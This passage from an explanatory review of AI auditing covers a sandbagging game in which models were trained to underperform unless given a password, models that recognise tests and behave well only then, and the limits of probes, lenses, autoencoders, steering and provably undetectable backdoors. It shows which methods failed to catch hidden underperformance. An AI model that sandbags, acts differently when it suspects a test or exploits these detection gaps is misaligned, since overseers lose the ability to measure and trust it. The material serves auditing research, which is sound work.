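The rules required a confidence of at least 90% for a sandbagger and at most 50% for an innocent model, and Taylor and colleagues suspect that the team exaggerated its confidence to meet them. The gap between 91% and 95% therefore means little. But the team still did worse than if it had called all five models innocent, which would have got three right. It classified one correctly in the first phase and two in the second.

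#### What transcripts and prompts found

Both sandbaggers were versions of Llama 3.3 70B that the red team had trained to copy the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Cedar learned to match the small model's full set of probabilities for each next token, so its wrong answers looked like a weak model's genuine errors. The blue team found nothing suspicious in them and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar".

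The team also tried to raise the models' scores with different instructions, expecting a sandbagger to improve more than an innocent model. The instructions included Bible verses and requests to do badly. Cedar improved less than the innocent Yew, and different innocent models responded to different prompts, so the team had no sound baseline. The team also failed to get the models to incriminate themselves.

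Oak did improve by 8 percentage points on the hacking puzzles, and the team correctly suspected it of sandbagging there, putting the chance at 75%. But the team was even more suspicious of Oak on a set of reasoning questions where it was not sandbagging, so the team's overall verdict was right partly for the wrong reason.

The oddest false alarm was over Yew, the trusted reference model with padding. The auditors found it suspicious that Yew repeated commands that had already failed, because they expected more from a model that appeared larger. An automated reader of transcripts made a similar mistake with Baobab, citing its accuracy of almost exactly 50% as a possible sign of calibrated cheating.

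In an earlier practice game with simpler models, the same black-box approach had caught one of two sandbaggers and accused none of the innocent models. At least one of those sandbaggers had learned from a model instructed to underperform, and it sometimes made obviously deliberate mistakes. The innocent models had no odd habits to distract the auditors. Cedar's success is good evidence that imitating a real weak model can defeat a competent team with 160 hours, but it does not show that sandbagging would be equally hard to spot if it arose without such training.

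#### What the probes found

The blue team trained its probes on examples of each model making true or false statements after being told to play an honest or a dishonest character. Cedar's deception scores were high across many tests, and higher than any other model's. The probes had detected something that weeks of reading and prompting had missed. After the game, the researchers confirmed that the scores fell when they gave Cedar its password.

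The auditors nevertheless gave the probes little weight, partly for good reasons. Double negatives set off the probes on Baobab and Oak, as the red team had hoped, and nobody found a clean way to correct for this. Maple's scores also looked high, but this was a calibration error that disappeared when the researchers used a larger set of ordinary conversations as the baseline. The probe the auditors relied on failed on Oak. They noticed because the scores did not rise when they instructed Oak to underperform, and they disregarded the result.

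The probes caught one of the two sandbagging models and would have raised suspicion about at least two models that were not sandbagging. The red team could not train its models directly against white-box detectors, so the probes may have looked better than they would against an opponent that could.

After the game, the researchers tried other white-box methods, now knowing which models were sandbagging. Sparse autoencoders found some suggestive features in both sandbaggers, including ones linked to errors and hedging. But in the unmodified Llama 3.3 70B, the most active feature on the tests concerned refusing unethical requests, which a blind auditor could easily have taken as a sign of sandbagging. Adding random noise to the weights sometimes improved a sandbagger's score, but it also improved the scores of models that were not sandbagging.

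#### What fine-tuning found

In the second phase, the team repeatedly trained every model except Yew on a single correct answer that a stronger model had written to a test question. Cedar's scores jumped. Training it on one science question even raised its score on the hacking puzzles by 17 percentage points and on noughts and crosses by 41. The team became almost certain that Cedar was a sandbagger.

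The team ran out of time before it could train Yew, or train Oak on the hacking puzzles. When the researchers later trained Oak on a hacking puzzle, its score rose by about 35 percentage points, which would probably have exposed it as a sandbagger. Training Oak on other tasks had no such effect, so an auditor who chose only those tasks would have cleared it. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests had exposed sandbaggers in earlier research, but it did not help here.

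Fine-tuning also improved models that were not sandbagging. Baobab, one of these, gained 10 percentage points on difficult science questions, so the team continued to accuse it of sandbagging. Most models became nearly perfect at noughts and crosses, because their opponent always played the same way and they could repeat the winning moves from the example. Taylor and colleagues conclude that it may be easier to remove sandbagging than to detect it. A developer who only wants to measure capabilities can fine-tune every model without knowing which ones were sandbagging, but someone investigating whether a model deceives its testers still has to detect it.

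The game supports giving auditors access to the weights more strongly than it supports interpretability. No control group spent the extra 80 hours on more prompting, though Cedar's improvement after a single example is hard to attribute to the extra time. A larger doubt is whether training would work as easily on real sandbaggers. Both sandbagging models in the game came from the same base model and had learned a fixed pattern of underperforming until given a password. A model that underperformed in pursuit of a goal might adapt to training meant to stop it.

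### Models that recognise a test

*Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) compares the problem to psychology experiments, in which people who know they are being studied may act differently. It also describes an early case in which Claude 3 Opus, while looking for information in a long text, said that an out-of-place sentence was probably there to test it.

Some invented numbers show how much this can weaken the evidence. Suppose a safe model always behaves well in a certain test and an unsafe one does so 10% of the time. Good behaviour is then ten times as likely from the safe model. Now suppose the unsafe model recognises the test 30% of the time and always behaves well when it does. It then behaves well 37% of the time (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1), so good behaviour is only 2.7 times as likely from the safe model. If it recognises the test 90% of the time, the ratio falls to 1.1,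 and good behaviour is almost no evidence that the model is safe.

Running more tests helps if the model recognises each one independently of the others. At a recognition rate of 30%, the unsafe model would pass ten such tests only about once in 21,000 attempts. But if the tests share a clue, so that the model recognises either all ten or none, it still passes all of them about 30% of the time. Anthropic had this problem with Claude Haiku 4.5. The test scenarios were variants of three basic stories, so Anthropic expected the model to recognise all of them, even where the model did not say so.

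#### How often models notice

Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether models would sabotage safety research while working as assistants at an AI company. Another model played the user and invented the results of the assistant's commands. An early version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 12.7% of cases without a written reasoning step and 17.1% with one. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rates were 26.5% and 36.3%. GPT-5 never mentioned this possibility, but the researchers could not read its reasoning.

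These figures do not measure how well a model can recognise a test. Opus 4.5 mentioned testing about half as often as Sonnet 4.5, but it did slightly better in some settings when the researchers asked both models directly to tell tests from real use.

Anthropic's system cards from 2026 give similar evidence. In June Anthropic described the rates of test recognition in Claude Mythos 5 as "significant, and not always verbalized". It also reported that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced suspicions of being tested significantly more often than its predecessors. In April Anthropic had tried to measure unspoken suspicions in Claude Mythos Preview. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of that system card, reports that the model's activations indicated that it suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests. This is a direct use for white-box methods, because the text alone would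 not have shown it, but the figure's reliability depends on the method used to translate the activations.

Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests models for deception, expects more capable models to be better at hiding that they have recognised a test. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but recommended investigating test recognition more deeply.

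#### Noticing a test and acting on it

A model that suspects it is being tested does not always change its behaviour. Souly and colleagues often saw models mention this suspicion, carry on with the task and later reason as if the situation were real. Suspicion also does not weaken the evidence if the model would be just as suspicious in real use. The researchers therefore separate clues in the environment, such as an implausible reply from a tool, from clues in the task itself.

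They removed most of the first by copying the tools and instructions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. When both the real and the simulated sessions involved ordinary programming, the best model identified the simulated one only 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Sessions that offered a chance to sabotage safety research remained easy to identify because the stakes were unusually high. Souly and colleagues think this may be partly unavoidable, because a model that met the same high-stakes task in real use might also suspect a test and behave equally well. They found no sabotage in any of the four models, but accept that a model that sabotages only when confident it won't be caught could have passed.

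Researchers can test whether recognising a test affects a model's behaviour by suppressing that recognition. *Measuring non verbalised eval awareness by implanting eval*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced suspicion that it was being tested more than 80% of the time in some tests designed to tempt it. When researchers suppressed the activations associated with that suspicion, the model was more likely to behave badly. At least some of its good behaviour in those tests therefore seems to have depended on recognising them.

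## What white-box methods measure

Some white-box methods measure what information a model's activations contain, while others measure what its output depends on. A method of the first kind can detect a suspicion of being tested, but it cannot show that the model acts on that suspicion.

### Information present and information used

Suppose a model decides whether to warn a user about a fault in some code. Its activations store two facts equally well: *a* is 1 if the fault is serious and −1 if it is not, and *b* is 1 if the user works for the model's developer and −1 otherwise. The model computes the score 3*a* + 0*b* and warns the user if the score is positive.

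Probes trained on the activations can recover both *a* and *b* every time. But the gradient of the score is 3 for *a* and 0 for *b*. Changing *a* from 1 to −1 moves the score from 3 to −3 and cancels the warning, while changing *b* has no effect. An auditor who fears that the model treats the developer's staff differently could wrongly take the probe for *b* as confirmation. The gradient is also limited, because it is 3 whether *a* is 1 or −1 and so doesn't show what the model has computed about the fault.

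*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) expresses this distinction using mutual information, which measures in bits how much one quantity reveals about another. The available information is what the activations reveal about a fact, and the used information is what the output reveals about it. In the example, if each fact's two values are equally likely, one bit is available about each fact. The model uses the whole bit about *a* and, if the facts are unrelated, none of the bit about *b*. But if *b* equals *a* in 90% of cases, the output reveals roughly 0.53 bits about *b*, even though the model still ignores *b*. Testing whether the model uses *b* therefore requires changing *b* while holding *a* fixed.

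Real models also store information that they barely use. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) describes a pattern in the activations of Llama 3.1 70B that tracks the model's uncertainty about its next token. Researchers pushed the activations across a range corresponding to a 0.93-unit change in this uncertainty, but the actual uncertainty changed by only 0.04 units in chats and 0.06 in web text.

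A probe can also miss information that affects a model's answer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied a model that counts objects in images. In the middle layers, replacing the parts of the activations that represent the objects changed the answer, even though probes could recover little about the count from them. In the last layer, probes read the count accurately from those parts, but replacing them no longer affected the answer.

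The table sorts the main methods by what they show.

| Method | What the auditor gets | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | A score for a property chosen in advance | Information present |
| Logit lens | A ranked list of tokens | Information present |
| Jacobian lens | A ranked list of tokens | Information the model tends to put into words |
| Sparse autoencoder | A list of active features with labels | Information present |
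| Activation oracle | An answer to a question | Information present |
| Natural-language autoencoder | A written description | Information present |
| Model diffing | A difference in activations, read with another tool | What training changed |
| Gradient attribution and relevance patching | A score for each part of the input or model | An estimate of what the output depends on |
| Circuit tracing | A graph of connected features | An estimate of how one output came about |
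| Activation patching and steering | The output of an altered model | What the output does when the activations change |

### Linear probes

At each token, a language model keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. Most white-box methods take this list at some chosen layer; call it *h*. A linear probe multiplies each number in *h* by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

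*s* = *w*·*h* + *k*.

A positive score means the property is probably present. To train the probe, researchers collect texts with the property (*y* = 1) and without it (*y* = −1), record the language model's activations, and choose *w* and *k* to minimise the average of log(1 + e^(−*ys*)). For a score of 3, this loss is about 0.05 if the text has the property and about 3.05 if it doesn't. Training the probe doesn't change the language model. *Telling FIBS* (2026) trains a probe this way at each of six layers to detect sabotage and deception.

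A probe needs labelled examples, so it can only be trained to detect something the auditor has already thought of. In a blind audit, the auditor usually suspects something general, such as deception, rather than a specific quirk, such as a fondness for Italian food.

The probe may also learn something that merely correlates with the property in the examples. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) shows this with activations that do not contain the concept. When the concept was unrelated to the model's main task, the probe was right about 50% of the time, as expected. Its accuracy rose as the concept and the task became more correlated in the data, because the probe was using information about the main task. Double negatives similarly set off the deception probes in the sandbagging game.

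Researchers train a probe separately from the model, so it can succeed by using information that plays no part in the model's predictions, as *Probing Classifiers* (2021) points out. Better examples would not solve this problem. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) compared the features a probe relied on with those that affected the model's output. Removing features that mattered to both reversed the output far more often than removing the same number that mattered only to the probe.

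### The logit lens and the Jacobian lens

A model's last step is to multiply the final residual stream by a fixed matrix, *W*, which gives a score called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The logit lens applies the same step to an earlier layer:

softmax(*W* norm(*h*)),

where "norm" is the model's usual rescaling. The auditor gets a ranked list of tokens for each position and layer. For example, such lists have shown multilingual models passing through an English-like stage before they produce a word in another language.

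As *U-Space* (2026) explains, using the logit lens amounts to assuming that the layers it skips do nothing. This is roughly true near the end of the model, but earlier layers encode information differently, so the list of tokens the lens produces there is often meaningless.

The Jacobian lens, introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, replaces the skipped layers with an estimate of their average effect. A Jacobian is a table of gradients, in this case showing how much each number in the final residual stream changes when each number in *h* changes slightly. Researchers compute it for a thousand prompts, at the same position and all later ones, and average the results into one matrix, *J*, for each layer. The lens is then

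softmax(*W* norm(*Jh*)).

At the last layer it gives the same result as the logit lens.

The list contains words that the activation makes the model more likely to produce, now or later. When researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five while introspecting, the lists included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The lists for a model trained to please reward models included "reward" and "bias". A blind auditor would have to pick such words out of lists for every layer and every token.

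The lens works only for concepts that fit in a single token. It is also noisy in roughly the first third of the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that the lens is informative from about 38% to 92% of the way through Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The lens averages gradients over many contexts, so it does not show what a particular decision depends on. Suppose a fact raises the score of a word by 2 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 2 in the other half. The average is zero, so the fact will not make the word appear in the lens's output, even for a prompt where the fact decides the answer. The averaging is meant to separate the model's general readiness to say something from how the model uses it in one prompt. But an auditor who wants to explain the model's answer to one prompt needs the context-specific effects that the averaging removes.

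### Sparse autoencoders

A single number in the residual stream rarely corresponds to one concept. A common explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than the stream has numbers by giving each concept its own direction, a pattern across many numbers. The patterns overlap, but this causes little confusion because only a few concepts are active at once. A sparse autoencoder is meant to recover these directions without labels for the concepts.

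In the version by Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, an encoder turns the activation into a longer list of feature strengths, *c*, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

*c* = ReLU(*Mh* + *k*)  and  *ĥ* = *M*ᵀ*c*.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each row of the matrix *M* is the direction of one feature, and *M*ᵀ is the same matrix with rows and columns exchanged. Other versions, such as the one in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026), learn separate matrices for the encoder and decoder. Training minimises

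‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + α‖*c*‖₁.

The first part, the reconstruction loss, is the squared difference between the original activation and the rebuilt one. The second part, the sparsity loss, is the sum of all feature strengths multiplied by a constant α. This loss keeps most features at zero.

The sparsity loss can erase faint signals. If a feature with true strength *z* does not overlap with any other, the loss is lowest when the feature is recorded as *z* − α/2, or as zero if *z* is below α/2. A weak trace of a hidden behaviour could be erased this way.

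The features come without names, so Cunningham and colleagues had a language model write a description of each feature from texts that activate it. The model then used the description to predict how active the feature would be on other texts, and the description's score was the correlation between predicted and real activity. The descriptions of the first five features in one layer scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. Predictions from the second description, "actions performed by a subject or object", were negatively correlated with the feature's real activity. An auditor who reads a list of descriptions usually can't tell which ones are accurate.

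Even a good label describes only what makes a feature active. To see what the feature does, researchers can remove it and check how the output changes. When Cunningham and colleagues removed a feature that was active on apostrophes, the main effect was to make a following "s" less likely, as one would expect if the model used the feature to write possessives and contractions.

### Activation oracles

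An activation oracle is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made theirs by fine-tuning a copy of the model under study. The auditor writes a prompt with placeholder tokens and a question, such as whether the text is positive. At each placeholder, the program adds the activation *v* to the oracle's own activation *h* in an early layer:

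*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ *v*/‖*v*‖.

The two vertical bars mean the length of a vector, so the formula rescales *v* to the length of *h*. Rescaling lets the oracle accept activations from many sources, but it also discards the activation's original strength.

The training data contained about a million examples of three tasks. In the first, the oracle answered questions about the hidden instructions a model had received. In the second, it answered yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a statement was true. In the third, it saw activations from up to 20 consecutive tokens and had to predict the tokens before or after them. The third task needs no human labels, so researchers can generate as much data for it as they like.

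The auditor gets a plain answer but no account of how the oracle reached it. Karvonen and colleagues report that the oracle often gives wrong answers and usually answers even when it has little information. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) stresses that the answer also depends on the question, so an auditor who never asks about submarines may not learn about them.

An oracle may answer correctly by reconstructing the text the model has just read, because activations contain a lot of information about that text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls this text inversion and says it makes oracles hard to evaluate. An auditor who already has the text gains nothing from it. To rule it out, Karvonen and colleagues trained models on facts about invented people and gave them prompts that contained only a name. The oracles for three open models recovered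 about 14% of the facts, compared with about 5% for untrained copies, so at least some of what they recovered came from the model and not from the prompt.

### Natural-language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replaced the sparse autoencoder's list of features with ordinary text. One language model, the verbaliser, turns an activation into a description. A second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimises the average of

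‖*h* − *R*(*t*)‖²,

where *t* is the verbaliser's text and *R*(*t*) is the reconstructor's attempt. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning: it writes several descriptions of an activation, and training makes the ones that led to better reconstructions more likely.

The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor always produces the average activation and 1 if it reproduces every activation exactly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reached values between 0.6 and 0.8.

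The loss doesn't require the text to be readable or true, so a private code would satisfy it just as well. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both models on ordinary summaries of the text leading up to each activation, which explained 0.3–0.4 of the variance, and then penalised the verbaliser for drifting too far from that style. They tested for a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering them and translating them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the descriptions' ordinary meaning.

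A description can also make an activation easier to reconstruct by copying the original text instead of explaining the activation. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested a version that reads 12 consecutive activations. Its descriptions repeated 11.2 consecutive tokens of the original text on average, compared with 2.8 for the standard version. A reconstructor given only the last 12 tokens of the text explained 0.64 of the variance, not far below the full system's 0.8. Much of the reconstruction score can therefore come from repeating the text, although this did not seem to harm the descriptions in the paper's other tests.

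The descriptions also contain made-up details. Given a passage about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a source that the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at neighbouring tokens. However, they could check only claims about the text, and there is no equivalent check for a claim that the model suspects it is being tested.

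They measured such suspicions by applying the method to 50 tokens from each transcript and counting the transcript if any of the 50 descriptions suggested one. Under this rule, if even one description in 1,000 were a false alarm, about 5% of transcripts with no such suspicion would be counted. The rule flagged two of 50 transcripts from Anthropic's own use of Claude Code, and both were conversations about designing tests. The descriptions had picked up the topic of the conversation, not what the model believed about its own situation.

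### Comparing a model with a reference model

Model diffing avoids some of these difficulties by looking only at what training changed. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) ran a fine-tuned model and the original on the same 10,000 texts, none of them chosen for its connection to the fine-tuning. For each of the first five tokens, it took the average difference in the middle layer:

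*d* = average of (*h* in the audited model − *h* in the reference model).

Averaging over many texts tends to cancel out whatever is particular to one text. With 10,000 unrelated texts, random variation shrinks by a factor of 100, while a shift present in every text stays the same size.

The difference is another list of numbers, so the auditor needs a tool such as the logit lens or Patchscope to read it. Patchscope inserts the difference into a prompt that repeats a simple pattern and records what the model writes next. The auditor can also add the difference to the model's activations as it writes. For a model that had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers, Patchscope produced "cat" and "kitty", and adding the difference made the model include a cat in a joke about a barista and a physicist.

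Averaging activation differences across texts hides changes that appear only under some condition. If fine-tuning alters the activations on one text in 1,000, the change appears in the average at a thousandth of its size and is likely to be lost in the remaining variation. The method therefore finds a rare behaviour only if training for it also changed the activations on ordinary text. The average difference also reflects everything else that training changed. This is manageable after narrow fine-tuning, but a developer's full training changes many things at once, most of them intended.

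The choice of reference model also matters. Szablewski and colleagues distinguish between an ancestor, which the audited model was trained from, and a sibling, which shares the audited model's origin. An outside auditor may have neither, and even a developer has no clean ancestor if the behaviour was already present in the earliest version it kept.

Without a reference model, an auditor can still apply probes, both lenses, sparse autoencoders, activation oracles and natural-language autoencoders to the audited model's raw activations, and can compute its gradients. But the auditor can't subtract the reference model's activations, so the hidden behaviour has to stand out from everything else the model is processing. The auditor can recover part of the benefit by comparing the model's activations on two prompts that differ in one respect, but must guess which respect matters.

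Some tools that read raw activations still depend on a reference model because they were trained on one. Karvonen and colleagues trained each oracle on the original model and then used it on fine-tuned versions. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that natural-language autoencoders trained on the original explained almost as much variance in lightly fine-tuned versions. An auditor who has only the final model would have to train the tool on that model. Both tools start as copies of the model they read, so they could then inherit its training to conceal something.

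### Gradients and relevance patching

Changing part of a model is the most direct way to learn whether an output depends on that part. Activation patching runs the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, copies one component's activation from the second run into the first, and measures how much the output score changes. In the toy example, replacing *a* = 1 with *a* = −1 changes the score by −6, and doing the same with *b* changes it by 0.

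A large model has too many components to test one at a time. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once by multiplying the change in each activation by the gradient of the score:

estimated effect = (new activation − old activation) · gradient.

For *a* this gives −2 × 3 = −6, and for *b* it gives −2 × 0 = 0. Both estimates are exact, but only because the toy score is linear. A different score might rise with *a* until *a* reaches 1 and then stay level. If *a* is 5, the gradient is 0, so the estimated effect of *a* is 0, but setting *a* to 0 would lower the score by 1.

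Gradients in deep networks are also noisy. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) introduces relevance patching, which keeps the formula but replaces the gradient with a different coefficient. To calculate this coefficient, the method passes the output score back through the layers and divides it among the components that contributed to it. It treats some quantities as fixed, such as the weights that determine how much each token draws on the others.

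Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared attribution patching and relevance patching with real activation patching on 100 pairs of prompts in which the model had to work out which of two people had received an object. For one type of component in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the real effects was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for relevance patching. This was one of the component types where relevance patching helped most, so the near-zero correlation shouldn't be taken as typical of attribution patching's gradient-based estimates.

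In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) measured how much real tools differ in whether they detect information that is merely present in a model or information the model uses. They trained small models to answer yes or no according to hidden rules about a few of ten named fields, such as the colour of a car. For 80 of these models, they converted each tool's output into an importance score for each of five fields. They then measured how much of the variation in the scores was explained by the identity of the field, and how much more was explained by whether the field was in the rule.

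| Tool | Explained by which field it was | Added by whether the field was in the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance patching | 3.4% | 55.5% |
| Gradient | 5.3% | 19.0% |
| Logit lens | 46.8% | 2.3% |
| Sparse autoencoder, raw features | 10.2% | 2.1% |
| Sparse autoencoder, features weighted by gradient | 0.5% | 0.1% |

The gradient-based scores largely tracked what the decision depended on, while the logit lens tracked what was in the text. This is partly because the logit lens score was the logit of the field's own name. The last row is more surprising, because its scores also used gradients but contained almost nothing about the rule. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder's features do not divide up the gradient well. So an auditor can't assume that a tool shows what the model uses just because it uses gradients.

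### Circuit tracing

Circuit tracing combines features with gradients to explain a single output. It represents the model's processing as a graph whose nodes are features of the kind a sparse autoencoder finds. Each arrow is an estimate of how much one feature contributed to another or to the output. In a simple version, the size of an arrow is the strength of the feature it starts from, multiplied by the gradient of the arrow's target with respect to that feature. In the toy example, with *a* and *b* both at 1, the arrow from *a* to the score has size 3 and the arrow from *b* has size 0.

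Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a graph of Claude Opus 4.6's internal features to study a case in which the model had to solve a sum with a calculation tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. In the graph, a feature for numbers ending in 91 was already active while the model read the question, and it outweighed a feature for numbers ending in 92 that came from the tool's result. The model had apparently worked out the sum before it called the tool and then relied on its own answer. Descriptions from a natural-language autoencoder had suggested this explanation, and the graph provided separate evidence for it.

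A graph like this applies to one output, and a different prompt may produce the same behaviour by another path. The graph also cannot include a concept if the autoencoder has no feature for it, and a bad feature label will make a correct arrow misleading.

### Steering, and reading compared with intervening

A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, built theirs from pairs of prompts that contained the same multiple-choice question but ended in different answers, one showing the behaviour and the other its opposite. The vector is the average difference in activations at the answer:

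*v* = average of (*h* with the behaviour − *h* without it).

They then replaced *h* with *h* + α*v* at every token after the user's prompt, where α sets the strength and can be negative. When a user proposed eating only dessert, adding a vector for sycophancy made Llama 2 call it a great idea, and subtracting the vector made the model advise against it. The method needs no reference model, because both sets of activations come from the same model.

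Steering can create the behavior it seems to reveal. If a model flatters people after an auditor adds a sycophancy vector, it may not have had a hidden tendency to flatter. The vector may also contain more than its label suggests. If *a* and *b* both change from −1 to 1 between the two sets of prompts, then *v* is 2 for each. Adding it raises the toy score by 6α, entirely through *a*, but an auditor who had built the prompts around *b* would attribute the increase to *b*.

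The strength of a steering vector is hard to choose. Large values degrade the text, and *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out that the same value can have different effects in different contexts, because adding a vector doesn't account for how much of the behaviour is already present. It can even slightly reduce the behaviour it is meant to increase. In one test on the larger Llama 2 model, adding the refusal vector raised the average probability of the refusing answer from 0.78 to 0.86, but adding the sycophancy vector lowered the probability of the sycophantic answer from 0.63 to 0.60.

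Patching can also mislead. If either of two facts is enough to produce an answer, changing only one doesn't change the answer, so an auditor who tests them separately can wrongly conclude that neither matters.

Intervening on a model shows what it does when something changes, which reading its activations cannot show. An intervention therefore partly carries out the experiment whose result an auditor may be trying to predict. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether white-box tools help predict how a model's behaviour will change when someone edits the prompt. The study allowed only tools that read activations, because steering or patching would come close to making the edit and observing the result.

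The same paper shows that the gap between reading and predicting can be large. The tools' output almost always mentioned both the part of the prompt that the edit would change and the behaviour in question. But for edits that did change the behaviour, descriptions from the natural-language autoencoder stated that this part of the prompt caused the behaviour in only 0.6% of cases, so the agent making the prediction had to infer the connection.

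An auditor who only wants to find a fault has no reason to avoid interventions such as steering or patching. But when these expose a behaviour, an edited prompt might have exposed it too, and editing a prompt requires no access to the activations.

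## What "needed" means and how to test for it

A white-box method can find a hidden behaviour without having been needed. People also use "needed" to make at least four different claims, and evidence for one may be irrelevant to the others.

| Claim | What would confirm it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Impossibility: no black-box method could find the behaviour | A mathematical proof | One black-box audit that finds it |
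| Budget: no black-box method finds it at a realistic cost | Strong black-box auditors keep failing, and a white-box audit of the same cost succeeds | A black-box method that reliably finds it within the budget |
| Uplift: a white-box method improves on the best black-box audit | The same auditor succeeds more often with the method added | No gain across many models, with an auditor able to use the method |
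| Independent check: white-box evidence is useful because it fails in different cases | The method catches models that the black-box audit missed | It misses the same models |

It isn't always clear which claim someone is making. The title of Casper and colleagues' paper calls black-box access insufficient, which sounds like the impossibility claim. But they conclude that more access allows "substantially more scrutiny", which is the uplift claim, and their point that white-box attacks are more efficient supports the budget claim.

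### Impossibility and cost

The impossibility claim is false if taken literally, because there are only finitely many inputs up to any given length and an auditor with unlimited time could try them all. Cryptographers avoid this problem by considering only efficient methods, whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved a version of the claim for efficient methods in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. They imagine a bank that pays a company to train a model to approve or reject loans. The company plants a backdoor using a digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The model approves any application that contains a valid signature, for example in the last digits of the amount requested, and otherwise behaves normally. If the signature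 scheme is secure, no efficient method without the key can find even one input on which this model differs from the model without the backdoor. The backdoor can also survive further training.

This is conclusive for a model that someone has sabotaged in this way, but it is weak evidence about other models, because there is no obvious reason why ordinary training would produce a signature checker.

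The proof's guarantee covers only auditors who send queries, so it also does not show that white-box methods would do better. An auditor with the weights might spot the signature check. But Goldwasser and colleagues also planted backdoors in two simpler kinds of model by tampering only with the random numbers used in training. Under different cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can detect these backdoors, even with the weights and the training data. Readings of a model's internals can also mislead an auditor, so a white-box method can be needed but not sufficient.

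One successful question refutes the impossibility claim for a particular model. A question about the Oxford study succeeded in Anthropic's auditing game, so the outside team's failure is evidence for the budget claim instead.

The budget claim is harder to establish. Random prompts can miss a rare behaviour that an auditor finds at once by guessing the right topic, and a prompting technique invented a year later could succeed where an audit had failed. White-box methods also use resources, such as the compute to train a sparse autoencoder, so a fair comparison would let the black-box auditor use the same amount on more prompts.

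### Uplift and independent checks

The direct test of uplift gives an auditor the best black-box methods and compares its performance with and without the white-box tool. Sheshadri and colleagues instead compared tools with each other. They found that the strongest black-box tools beat the white-box ones, but each of their agents had only one added tool, so the result does not show whether adding a white-box tool would improve an agent that already had the best black-box one.

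A weak tool can still be valuable as an independent check. Suppose a black-box audit misses 20% of models with a hidden behaviour and a white-box method misses 50%. If the misses are unrelated, only 10% of the models get past both. If the white-box method misses every model that the black-box audit missed, 20% still go undetected. The check's value therefore depends on how often the white-box method succeeds on the models that the black-box audit missed, which can't be determined from its overall success rate. One such check worked in the sandbagging game, where the deception probes' scores for Cedar were high.

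An extra check also adds false alarms. If two methods each have a 10% false positive rate and their errors are independent, an auditor who flags a model whenever either method does will have a 19% false positive rate.

### The elicitation confounder

To measure the uplift from a white-box tool, researchers have to separate what the tool reads inside the model from what the auditor could have learned by asking. Zhong and colleagues call the error of confusing the two the elicitation confounder. When questioning alone can recover a behaviour, an apparent gain from the tool may come from better questioning rather than the model's internals.

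Suppose an auditor with a sparse autoencoder discovers a model's bias toward Italian food 60% of the time, and an auditor without one discovers it 40% of the time. If the autoencoder's output came with fifty extra replies from the model, those replies might explain the whole difference. The whole difference might also arise because the second auditor didn't ask the model for restaurant recommendations.

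*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) argues that published tests of tools that put activations into words have had a similar problem. The tests gave a model a text and then checked whether a tool could use the model's activations to answer a question, such as which currency a country uses. As a control, Li and colleagues gave a language model the original text and the question but no activations.

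They compared this control with Patchscopes and with latent interpretation tuning, which works much like an activation oracle. On Llama 3.1 8B, the control and latent interpretation tuning both averaged 64% correct. On Ministral 8B, the control scored 68% and latent interpretation tuning 61%. Patchscopes scored 38% on Llama and 27% on Ministral. A tool could therefore do well on these tests without revealing anything about the model beyond the model's input text. In a further experiment, the language model behind the tool had information that the target model lacked, and its answers often came from that information.

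These tests could not have established that such tools reveal anything internal, because it was possible to pass them without the activations. The tools may still reveal internal information that these tests did not isolate.

### A ceiling on the gain

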